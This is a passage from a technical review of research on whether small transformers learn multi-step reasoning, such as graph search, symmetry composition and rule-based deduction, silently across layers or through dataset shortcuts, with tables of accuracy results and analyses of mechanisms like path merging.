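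A model trained on the same biased puzzles with the chain written out behaved much like the two-layer model that applies one rule after another. This comparison is cleaner than the one on trees because the puzzles and the question stayed the same and only the required output changed.

The answer-only version of the tree task removes one edge from each tree. The answer is 0 if the edge was on the path to the goal and 1 if it was on another branch. Maltoni and Ferrara's full model reached 80 to 90 per cent after 50 epochs, which surprised them because the task looked harder than the implication task. They traced its success to the tree-generating program, which they had taken from Brinkmann and colleagues. The program first builds the path from randomly chosen nodes and then attaches the other nodes in numerical order, so a child whose parent is not on the path always has a higher number than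 its parent.

Because of this, an edge such as 12→6, which runs from a higher number to a lower one, shows that 12 is on the path. If 12 is not the root and no edge leads to it, the missing edge was on the path too, and the answer is 0. A model could check this with a couple of lookups, however long the path is. When Maltoni and Ferrara removed the numbering bias and left the task otherwise unchanged, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent, which is strong evidence that their model had depended on the bias. They do not specify which trick it used.

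Even the remaining few points above chance may not come from following paths. If the removed edge leads directly to the goal, the goal no longer appears in the edge list, so a model can answer 0 without searching.

### Silent steps in a fixed order

Other models trained on answers alone have learned to take silent steps. Wang and colleagues' three-layer model, for example, takes two. A post on the forum LessWrong, *training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, describes an attempt to train a model to take more. The experimenter began with a chain of plus and minus signs, in which each variable equals an earlier one or its negative. The model learned to count the minus signs, much as Maltoni and Ferrara's model had learned to count letters.

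The experimenter then switched to the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, three rotations and three reflections. The model reads up to six of them and has to name the single symmetry that results from applying them in order. A count is not enough, because a rotation followed by a reflection generally gives a different result from the same two in reverse order. One solution is to keep a running result and update it at each symbol, with one update per layer.

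Transformers that use the same weights in every layer usually learned to do this from the answer alone, possibly because they have to learn the update only once rather than separately for each layer. Ordinary transformers learned only part of the procedure, and only from some random starting weights. They did better when each problem was weighted by the square of its length, and when they were trained on the answer before being trained on every token. Even then, the results were inconsistent.

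In one successful eight-layer model, the logit lens found the running results at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, although the second was read correctly only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance. An intervention also supports the procedure. Zeroing the vectors at each position at the last layer where a step-by-step method could still use them destroyed the model's accuracy for most positions, while zeroing them after that layer did no harm.

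A second model, trained on every token from the start, showed no running results and began to converge on the answer by layer 3. The post concludes that this model had memorized a table of all 6<sup>6</sup> = 46,656 sequences. The measurements do rule out one step per layer, but the model could instead have computed the answer in parallel. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that multilayer networks can combine neighbouring elements in pairs, then combine the results, and so finish a sequence of *k* elements in about log *k* layers. Six elements take three rounds. The logit lens test would have missed intermediate results such as the combination of the third and fourth symbols, because they are not running results from the start of the sequence.

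In this experiment, answer-only training worked better than training on every token, which seems to contradict Maltoni and Ferrara's results. But the additional tokens here were the problem's randomly chosen symbols, which contain no information about the intermediate results, whereas in the implication task they were the steps themselves. The symbols also appear in the order the model has to use them, so it never has to search a shuffled list for the next step.

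### How deep a search can answers teach?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) returned to star graphs to measure how many silent steps a model can learn when it must also search. Each model had to give only the first node on the correct branch, and it trained on graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of edges from the centre to the goal (3 in the example above). The model therefore has no easier problems to learn from first, and it gets credit only if the whole search succeeds.

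To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

where *k* is the number of branches. A random choice among the centre's neighbours scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For each model, the table lists the greatest depth at which it was reliably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

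| Model | Training or prompting | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer had eight layers with one head each. With 100,000 training graphs, it scored 1.00 at depth 3 for two to five branches and failed with ten. At depth 4 it failed for every number of branches, and versions with up to 32 layers, eight heads or a width of 512 did no better. At depth 3, the model only has to find two nodes when working back from the goal, so it succeeded over about as many steps as Wang and colleagues' model did. The results are also consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's failures, since the branches in their test of the first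 node had at least four nodes beyond the centre.

Where the small model succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges of the correct branch. In the attention maps for four and five branches, early layers attend to the goal and later layers to edges closer to the centre. This looks like backward chaining, learned without any written path, but Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the attention to confirm it.

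Training went through two stages. The model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gave it chance accuracy. It then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan had proposed a reason the second stage is so difficult. If a search consists of *l* operations and the model could learn any of |*C*| candidates for each, there are |*C*|<sup>*l*</sup> combinations. When a single wrong operation makes the answer wrong, a nearly correct combination scores no better than a useless one, so training cannot reach the correct combination through gradual improvement.

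The models could search deeper than they could learn to search directly. Qwen3-32B stayed at chance when Xu and colleagues trained it on depth 6, but after training on depth 5 it was above chance at depths up to 8. When the large open models were trained to write out the path back from the goal, they needed only about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly.

Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer to write this backward path, then removed the written nodes one at a time, starting with the goal. On graphs with two branches, the model eventually searched to depth 6 without writing any nodes, twice the depth it had learned from answers alone. A network of this size can therefore carry out a search that it doesn't learn from answers alone. With more branches, the method brought no improvement beyond depth 3, so capacity probably matters as well.

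Gradually removing the written steps is a curriculum, and its success on two-branch graphs supports the idea that easier stages can make a deep search learnable. Xu and colleagues point to a similar contrast with Saparov and colleagues, whose small models trained on shallow and deep searches together and learned much deeper searches. The two studies used different graphs, so training the same star-graph transformer on several depths at once would be a fairer comparison.

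The limits for the large models are less certain. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples. Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so GPT-5.4's result is a lower bound on what it could learn.

### The order of the premises

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, tested how much the order of the steps matters. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on arithmetic problems such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and the model had to give the value of c directly. All results are modulo 23, so a random guess is right about 4 per cent of the time. The training problems had one to five steps.

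When the equations always came in the order of the calculation, the model solved every test problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99 per cent of six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on either. Activation patching indicated that it worked step by step. The researchers changed the numbers in the first two equations, in some cases changing the result of the second equation and in others keeping it the same. When the result stayed the same, patching had much less effect from the third step on, as expected if later steps use only that result.

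With the equations in varied order, a model trained on the same kind of problem solved only about 40 per cent of five-step problems. It did well as long as no variable came after a minus sign:

| Variables that follow a minus sign | Accuracy on five-step problems in random order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 2% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them, without working out the variables. For the example above, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which is correct in any order. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the shortcut fails because the 6 and the 2 must be subtracted, though neither has a minus sign in front of it. About a third of the five-step problems have no variable after a minus sign, which accounts for most of the 40 per cent.

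More data weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. The researchers trained a larger, pretrained GPT-2 model on 500,000 different five-step templates and on shorter problems. On problems in random order, it was almost perfect with up to two variables after minus signs, but solved only 44 per cent of those with four. That is still far above chance, and adding up the numbers with their visible signs can't explain it. The larger model must have learned at least some of how the equations depend on each other, so the claim that such models rely only on shortcuts is too strong.

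The ordered problems are easier partly because the previous result the model needs is always in the preceding equation. In a shuffled list, the model has to search for the right equation at every step. Maltoni and Ferrara shuffled both their rules and their edges, so their answer-only models had to learn both the search and the deduction from one digit per puzzle.

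## Models that search from every node at once

Maltoni and Ferrara's answer-only models memorized their puzzles or found shortcuts. Saparov and colleagues also trained small transformers to output a single answer token from a shuffled list of edges, but they used 883 million examples and a generator designed to make shortcuts useless. Their best model learned to search 20 steps ahead with six layers, so it must cover more than one step per layer. The analysis suggests that the model works on every node in parallel. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes it can reach, or the set of nodes that can reach it, and every layer merges these sets into larger ones.

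### Graph search as proof search

Each puzzle is a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way edges in which no path leads back to where it began. A node may have several parents, unlike in a tree, so working backward from the goal can also involve a choice. The model reads the edges, a start node and a goal that the start can reach, and outputs the next node on a path to the goal. One example has the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, start 8 and goal 6. The model must choose between 3 and 4, and the correct answer is 3.

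The same puzzle becomes a proof if 8 stands for "Alice is a mammal", 3 for "Alice is warm-blooded", 6 for "Alice can shiver", 4 for "Alice has fur", 1 for "Alice sheds" and 2 for "Alice is a bird". Each edge becomes a rule, such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded". The task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal, and the correct next step is to conclude that she is warm-blooded.

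This translation works in both directions. Applying the rules along a path one after another proves the goal. If every rule has one premise and there is one given fact, any proof of the goal contains a path, because it contains a chain in which each rule starts from the previous rule's conclusion. The equivalence doesn't hold for rules with two premises, since such a rule is not an edge. When Saparov and colleagues replaced the edges with English sentences about invented categories, training went much as it had with numbers.

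### How far ahead the model must look

Saparov and colleagues measure a puzzle's difficulty by its lookahead,

$$L = \min\Bigl\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\Bigr\}$$

where *P* is the path from the start to the goal and the *S<sub>i</sub>* are the paths that leave the start and share no other node with *P*. The bars stand for length in edges. The formula takes a minimum because a search from the start can end in two ways. It can reach the goal, or it can follow every wrong branch to a dead end, which leaves only one possible answer. In the example, the path to 6 and the wrong branch through 4 to 1 both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2.

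In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) define lookahead as the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to determine the next node. Breadth-first search moves one edge outward from the start in each round. An unbranched chain of any length has a lookahead of 1, because its start has only one child. A long path can also have a lookahead of 1 if every side branch is a single leaf, as in some of Brinkmann and colleagues' trees.

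### Three kinds of training graph

In the naive distribution, the generator puts the nodes in order and gives each one random parents from the nodes before it. A node gets one parent with probability 5/8, and two, three or four parents with probability 1/8 each. These graphs rarely require much search, because most have a lookahead of 1 or 2 and values above 6 almost never occur.

The generator for the balanced distribution first picks a lookahead *L*, with every value equally likely. It then builds a path of *L* edges from the start to the goal and attaches at least one wrong branch of *L* or more edges to the start. At this point only the start has no parent, which a model could exploit, so the generator adds a chain that leads into the start, along with extra nodes that have up to three parents and three children. Finally, it renumbers all nodes at random, which rules out the kind of numbering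 bias that Maltoni and Ferrara found in the tree task.

The third distribution consists of star graphs whose branches vary in number and length. All graphs have at most 41 nodes, so the largest possible lookahead is 20, which occurs when a graph has two branches of 20 edges each.

The model has the GPT-2 architecture with six layers and one attention head per layer, but no causal mask. Every position can attend to every other, so unlike in Tian and colleagues' model, the order of the edges doesn't restrict which stretches of a path the model can join. Each node number and each position has its own coordinate in the input vector. Saparov and colleagues give the hidden dimension as 16, but this can't be the full width of the residual stream, because 41 nodes and 128 positions need 169 coordinates.

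The researchers generated new examples throughout training instead of reusing a fixed set, and filtered out any that matched a test puzzle. The total of 883 million is almost 6,000 times the number of trees that Brinkmann and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on naive graphs, on star graphs and on balanced graphs with different lookaheads:

| Training graphs | Naive | Star | *L* = 4 | *L* = 5 | *L* = 12 | *L* = 14 | *L* = 16 | *L* = 20 |
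|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The model in the first row does well on naive graphs, but on balanced graphs its accuracy falls between lookaheads 4 and 5 to roughly what it would get by picking a branch at random. From lookahead 14 on, its accuracy stays near 50 per cent because the graphs have room for only two branches that long. Testing the model only on naive graphs would make it appear to have learned to search. The star-trained model does well on balanced graphs but poorly on naive ones, possibly because no node in a star has more than one parent.

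Saparov and colleagues succeeded on star graphs, where Bachmann and Nagarajan's models and Xu and colleagues' small transformer failed. Besides the mixture of branch lengths, the much larger number of examples and the lack of a causal mask may have helped. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that Saparov and colleagues did not test decoder-only models, which have the mask, on star graphs.

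### Merging sets of reachable nodes

The hypothesis is that each node's vector stores a set of nodes it can reach, which at first contains only the node itself. In each layer, the node attends to another node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. If both sets cover the same distance, the combined set covers twice that distance.

In a chain of eight edges, A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→I, the set stored at A would grow like this:

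| Layer | A copies from | Set held there | New set at A | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | A, B | 1 |
| 2 | B | B, C | A, B, C | 2 |
| 3 | C | C, D, E | A to E | 4 |
| 4 | E | E, F, G, H, I | A to I | 8 |

A can add four new nodes in layer 4 only because E's set also grew in the earlier layers. The distance covered doubles with each layer, so five layers cover 16 edges and six cover 32. To answer the question, the model then only has to find the child of the start node whose set contains the goal.

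Saparov and colleagues call this exponential path merging. It uses the positions of all nodes, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model prepares partial paths in only a few registers.

### Why a logarithmic number of layers is enough

The example follows a general method called repeated squaring. Let *R<sub>t</sub>*(*i*, *j*) mean that there is a path of at most 2<sup>*t*</sup> edges from *i* to *j*. Then

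$$R_0(i,j) \iff i=j \ \text{ or } \ i\to j$$

$$R_{t+1}(i,j) \iff R_t(i,k) \text{ and } R_t(k,j) \text{ for some node } k$$

The second line holds because any path of at most 2<sup>*t*+1</sup> edges can be cut near the middle into two paths of at most 2<sup>*t*</sup> edges each, and *k* is the node at the cut. If *R<sub>t</sub>* is written as a table of zeros and ones, the step amounts to multiplying the table by itself. The shortest path between two nodes never visits a node twice, so in a graph with *n* nodes it has at most *n* − 1 edges. The search therefore needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, rounded up, which is six for a graph with 41 nodes.

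*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) turns this recurrence into a transformer that decides whether one node can reach another in any graph with *n* nodes. The construction needs two layers per round, 18 further layers and *n*<sup>3</sup> blank tokens as working memory. For 41 nodes, it needs 30 layers and 68,921 blank tokens, far more than the trained model has. The proof is meant to show how depth must grow with graph size, not to describe an efficient network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for graphs of every size.

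The paper also proves that a logarithmic number of written steps does not give a fixed-depth transformer the same power. Vertical reasoning can therefore use its steps more efficiently than horizontal reasoning on this problem, because each layer updates every position, while a written step adds only one token. For Horn clauses with several premises, however, a logarithmic number of layers is probably not enough.

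Attention is important here because it can connect any two positions. Graph neural networks, which pass information only along the graph's edges, need a depth that grows as a power of the number of nodes, according to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024). In the chain above, such a network could not move information from E to A in one layer. An idealized transformer can even carry out repeated squaring by looping a single layer, as *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves.

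How fast the range grows with depth depends on the architecture. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, constructed transformers with *k* ≥ 3 layers that can check, before writing each move, whether the goal is within 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> edges. Six layers give a range of nine, less than the trained model's 20. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer for undirected graphs. Its range triples with each layer because the attention multiplies three copies of the stored connections, two to compute the attention weights and one as the values. When they trained such models, the predictions were reliable only for nodes up to 9 edges apart with two layers and 27 with three, as the theory predicts.

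A model that has enough layers for this algorithm may still not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, although these chains are within its range. They attribute the failure to a shortcut that predicts a connection when both nodes have many edges. The model generalized to the chains after they removed training graphs whose distances exceeded its range. Saparov and colleagues had to add difficult graphs instead, but both changes made a real search more useful than a shortcut for fitting the data.

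### Either direction is possible

A path from A to I can be recorded at A, by storing I as a node that A can reach, or at I, by storing A as a node that can reach I. The hypothesis does not specify which, and both take the same number of layers.

To find out which one the models use, Saparov and colleagues counted the merges between nodes on the path to the goal in 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, each node copied mainly from the node just before it in layers 1 and 2, from two nodes before it in layer 3 and from four nodes before it in layer 4. These distances match the table above but run in the opposite direction, so each node collects its ancestors. The researchers describe this as searching backward from the goal.

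In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, most merges ran backward in layers 1 and 4 but forward in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on a model's random starting weights. The comparison includes only one model per training set, so it can't separate the effects of starting weights and training data.

"Backward" also has a weaker meaning here than in the tree model, where the deduction heads start at the goal and climb. If every node collects its ancestors, most of this work doesn't depend on the goal. One way to test this is to change the start and the goal but keep the edges, which should leave the merges in the early layers largely unchanged.

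The strategy also differs from forward chaining that derives every consequence of the given facts. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) defines this kind of search by a frontier that begins with the start node *r*:

$$F_0=\{r\}, \qquad F_{d+1}=\{v : u\to v \text{ for some } u\in F_d\}$$

The frontier follows all branches at once but advances only one edge per round, so it takes eight rounds to get from A to I. The known consequences are all the nodes that have been in the frontier so far. Path merging reaches I in four layers but needs a separate set for every node, so 41 nodes require 1,681 yes-or-no entries instead of 41.

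In the proof about Alice, expanding the consequences yields new facts about her, all of which depend on her being a mammal. Merging sets yields new rules, such as "if Alice is a mammal, she can shiver". Some of these rules are never used in the proof, such as "if Alice is a bird, she can shiver". The model can repeatedly halve the remaining distance because it derives rules for the later part of the proof before establishing whether they will be useful.

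### Reconstructing the computation

Saparov and colleagues tested the hypothesis by reconstructing a computation graph for each puzzle, a map of the attention links that carry information to the answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the puzzle and store its activations, attention weights and output logits.
2. In the last layer, change each attention weight at the final position, once to zero and once to the largest weight in its row. If either change lowers the logit of the model's prediction by more than *α* = 0.4, mark the link as important. The increase is necessary because some heads attend to every position except one, and the exception carries the information.
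3. Make the same changes in the earlier layers. A link is important if a change lowers the prediction's logit by more than 0.4, or if it shifts the logarithm of an important last-layer weight by more than √*d*/*κ*<sub>1</sub>. Here *d* is the model dimension and *κ*<sub>1</sub> = 20.
4. Find out what each important link depends on. Replace a node number in the puzzle with an unused one, or erase the code for a position, while keeping the earlier attention patterns fixed. If this changes the match between query and key by more than √*d*/*κ*<sub>2</sub>, with *κ*<sub>2</sub> = 10, the link depends on that piece of information.
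5. Build the map from the first layer up. Each position initially holds only its own token and place in the sequence. A link is explainable if the positions at its two ends already hold everything it depends on, and the receiving position then gains this information. Drop any link without an explainable route to the output.

These interventions are expensive. By the researchers' formula, 2,000 puzzles require almost 200 million runs of the model for each piece of information tested.

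Saparov and colleagues then classified the links and kept only those that merge two sets or copy from nodes connected to the start or the goal. They counted a puzzle as explained if an unbroken series of merges brought all the correct path's nodes to the final position. The 2,000 puzzles comprised 100 naive graphs and 1,900 balanced graphs, with 100 balanced graphs for each lookahead from 1 to 19.

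For the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, path merging explained 92 to 99 per cent of the puzzles in each group. For an untrained control model, it explained 5 per cent each of the naive graphs and the graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others, so the method doesn't find merges in every network.

However, the explained share says little about whether the model answers correctly:

| Model | Explained, *L* = 5 | Correct, *L* = 5 | Explained, *L* = 19 | Correct, *L* = 19 |
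|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 98% | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Naive | 88% | 26% | 67% | 52% |

The naive-trained model counts as explained on 88 per cent of puzzles with lookahead 5, although it is close to guessing, possibly because the criterion considers only the correct path. If merges also carry nodes from the wrong branches to the final position, the model may still be unable to tell which branch leads to the goal. A trained model that fails is a more demanding control than an untrained one, and against this control the merges are not enough to explain the right answers. A stronger test would disable every link not classified as a merge and check whether the model still solves the puzzle.

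The discarded links matter for the same reason. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging, and the explained share doesn't measure how much these contribute.

The models also don't double their range at every opportunity. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, between 69 and 86 per cent of merges were maximal, depending on the puzzles. Saparov and colleagues explain that training doesn't push the model to do better, because it has more layers than it needs. They give the same explanation for why a model trained on lookaheads up to 12 doesn't generalize to all larger ones. Its accuracy was 99 per cent at lookahead 13 and 96 per cent at 14, but fell to 84 at 15 and 53 at 17. A model that always merged the largest sets should not have this limit.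 The explanation is plausible but untested, and the share of maximal merges in this model did not drop at the lookaheads where it failed.

### Larger graphs and larger models

The task gets harder to learn as the graphs get larger. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to 50 nodes, using 14 random starting points for each size. After 236 million examples, almost none of the models trained on the largest graphs had reached 99.5 per cent training accuracy. Eight layers are enough for repeated squaring on graphs of this size, so the difficulty is in learning the algorithm.

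They then fixed the maximum size at 31 nodes and compared models with 0.9, 1.3, 6.0 and 60.4 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The larger models reached an early plateau sooner, but model size had no clear relationship to the amount of training needed to solve the task. Decoder-only models with a newer way of encoding positions had the same problems.

These comparisons have two weaknesses. Each model size had only four runs, and results varied widely between runs, so a moderate benefit from size could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also enlarged the models by making them wider, so it remains unclear whether more layers would make the algorithm easier to learn. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studied a related task, in which models learned the connections of one fixed graph from separate training examples, and found that increasing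 model size helped more on grids than on disconnected chains.

Saparov and colleagues also tested whether writing out steps would help. In one version, the model received a graph and the nodes visited so far in a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end and then backtracks. The model had to give the next node. This didn't require looking ahead, and three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two are enough in principle. Still, the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger models needed fewer examples but used so much more computation on each that training took more computation overall.

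The other version, selection-inference, splits each search step in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names such a child. Four-layer models also struggled with this on larger graphs, and making them wider did not help. Saparov and colleagues report that the models selected nodes well but named their children poorly. This is surprising, because naming a child only requires finding an edge from the given node to an unvisited one. Horizontal reasoning removes the need for a deep search, but each step still requires a lookup in a shuffled list, which these models had trouble learning when the list was long.

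### The forecast about scale

Saparov and colleagues conclude from these results that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. They acknowledge that much larger models might learn to do it, and suggest gradual curricula and looped transformers as alternatives. The forecast goes far beyond the measurements, which cover models with up to 60 million parameters, graphs with up to 50 nodes and a narrow set of training methods.

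Rameshkumar, Saparov and colleagues tested the forecast on large models. They used graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and let the models write out their reasoning. They tested two reasoning models from early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, whose accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. OpenAI's larger o3 found 10 per cent of the paths at lookaheads of 300 and 512 when there were two branches, and none when there were more.

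Large transformers can therefore search well beyond 20 steps, at least when they write the steps out. This doesn't directly refute the forecast, because these models had additional training through reinforcement learning, and it doesn't show how far they can search without writing out the steps. Newer models can also fail on large graphs. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered about 60 per cent of the questions that involved counting reachable nodes, but its reasoning effort was set to low, so this doesn't measure its best performance.

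R1's errors resemble those of the small models. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 reasoning traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 overlooked an edge leading out of a node it was exploring, although it had listed that edge earlier.

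## Deeper models that apply rules with several premises

A single graph edge cannot represent the rule "if A and B, then C", because neither A nor B proves C alone. A model that stores which nodes can be reached from each node, as those of Saparov and colleagues appear to do, would also have to store the other premises each conclusion depends on. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers to solve puzzles with such rules both directly and with a chain of thought. On a kind of puzzle that was new to the model, direct answers from eight-layer models were clearly worse than answers with a chain of thought. With 48 layers or more, the direct answers were about as good, as long as the puzzles were no deeper than those in training.

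### From paths to trees

If A is a fact and the rules are A→B and A∧B→C, where ∧ means "and", the first round of forward chaining derives only B, because the second rule needs B, which is not yet known. The second round uses A and B to derive C. A model that split the second rule into the edges A→C and B→C would reach C in one round. That conclusion is correct here, but the model would also reach C if the rule A→B were missing, and then it would be wrong.

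A proof of C is now a tree with one branch for each premise. If *K*<sub>0</sub> is the set of given facts, each round of forward chaining adds every conclusion whose premises are all known:

$$K_{t+1} = K_t \cup \{\,Q : \text{some rule } P_1\wedge\dots\wedge P_n\to Q \text{ has all its premises in } K_t\,\}$$

The depth of a provable query is the number of rounds until it first appears.

A transformer can carry out one such round per layer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, proved this by setting the weights of BERT, a 12-layer language model without a causal mask, by hand. The first layer parses the text and gives each rule a vector with room for three premises and a conclusion. In every later layer, attention compares each premise with the conclusions of all the rules and copies over whether it holds. The MLP then combines the three values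 *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$v = 10\,\bigl[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2.4)\bigr]$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Attention delivers at least 0.8 for a premise that holds and at most 0.2 for one that doesn't. If all three premises hold, the sum is at least 2.4 and *v* is 1. If any premise doesn't hold, the sum is at most 2.2 and *v* is 0. The construction pads shorter rules with dummy premises that always hold. With *n* layers, it solves every puzzle up to depth *n* − 2.

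### Hard in the worst case, shallow on average

Deduction with Horn clauses is P-complete. An ordinary computer can do it in time proportional to the length of the rules, but it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to speed up by working in parallel. If it could always be done in a number of parallel rounds bounded by some power of the logarithm of the problem's size, so could every problem solvable in polynomial time, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. Graph reachability is easier to parallelize, since repeated squaring takes only a logarithmic number of rounds.

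In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that constant-depth circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. Such a transformer therefore cannot handle Horn clauses at every input size unless these circuits can solve every polynomial-time problem. As they point out, this does not rule out solving small problems. A puzzle with 30 statements and at least one fact needs at most 29 rounds, because each round has to add a statement. The construction of Zhang and colleagues can therefore solve it with 31 layers.

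Randomly generated puzzles rarely come close to that limit. Hari and Vishkin (2023), in *Empirical Challenge for NC Theory*, drew random facts and two-premise rules for *n* statements and counted the parallel rounds. With fewer than two rules per statement, the number of rounds grew in proportion to log *n*. With more rules, it still grew in proportion to log *n*, except at one critical share of facts, where it grew in proportion to *n*. At three rules per statement, this critical share is about 9.8 per cent.

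Success on random puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles the worst case, and it may not require many steps. Vompa and Tammet found that the number of provable queries falls exponentially with depth, even when every puzzle has 30 statements, 30 rules and three facts. Researchers have to deliberately select deep puzzles for training and testing.

### More rules, more proofs

Zhang and colleagues selected puzzles in this way and trained BERT on 80,000 of them for each depth from 0 to 6. Each puzzle has 5 to 30 predicates (here, simple statements such as "Alice is happy") and rules with one to three premises. Two programs generate the puzzles. Rule-Priority (RP) draws facts and rules at random, then works out the answer. Label-Priority (LP) first assigns truth values to the predicates, then draws rules that agree with them. A variant called LP\* allows more alternative proofs.

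Both programs can produce every puzzle that the rules of the task allow, so a model that had learned to deduce should do well on both. BERT did not:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| RP | LP | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| LP | LP | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| LP | RP | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| RP and LP | LP\* | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

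One statistical shortcut is to use the number of rules to guess the answer. An extra rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so the answer is yes more often in puzzles with more rules. It is yes in 92.7 per cent of RP puzzles with 80 rules. Zhang and colleagues discarded puzzles to remove this correlation from most of the training data. At depth 6, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent on the RP puzzles to 88.3 per cent on the balanced ones, which is good evidence that it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on balanced puzzles was more accurate on LP at the same depth, scoring 68.1 per cent compared with the original model's 57.3 per cent.

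This bias follows from the logic itself, whereas the biases in the implication and tree tasks came from flaws in the generator. It is also one of many such biases. For instance, facts work like extra rules, and rules with more premises are harder to satisfy. To balance just one combination of three such features, Zhang and colleagues would have had to generate at least 56 times as many puzzles as they kept.

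They conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The first two rows of the table also fit a mixed strategy, in which the model applies rules for a few rounds and guesses when the proof is deeper. That explanation fits the model trained on LP less well, since it was near chance on RP at depth 2.

### How deep is a query with no proof?

A provable query has the same depth whether the search runs forward from the facts or backward from the query. For an unprovable query, the two depths can differ widely. Suppose that the only fact is A, the query is F, and the rules are C→D, D→E and E→F. A backward search goes from F to E, D and C before it fails, so the depth is 3. No rule applies to A, so a forward search stops at once and the depth is 0.

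Zhang and colleagues measured the depth of unprovable queries backward from the query. Vompa and Tammet examined RP puzzles balanced in this way and found that the unprovable ones were mostly shallow when measured forward from the facts. In a provable puzzle of depth 3, the facts yield at least three rounds of new conclusions, while in an unprovable puzzle with the same label they often yield almost no new conclusions. A model can use this difference to guess the answer without checking whether any of the conclusions is the query.

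Vompa and Tammet therefore define the depth of an unprovable query as the number of rounds until forward chaining runs out of new conclusions, and they balance provable and unprovable queries by this measure. Some of the correlation probably survives, because the count for a provable query stops when the query appears, even if later rounds would add other conclusions. Provable puzzles can therefore have longer chains of consequences than unprovable ones of the same depth.

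### Three changes to the training

Vompa and Tammet train on RP puzzles with up to 30 predicates and depths from 0 to 6, using 50,000 puzzles for each combination of depth and answer. The tests add LP and LP\* puzzles and go up to 60 predicates and depth 12. The base model has eight layers with four heads each, a width of 256, no MLPs and about 2.2 million parameters. Each input vector also contains a label for the token's role, such as fact, premise or conclusion, so the model doesn't have to work out the syntax.

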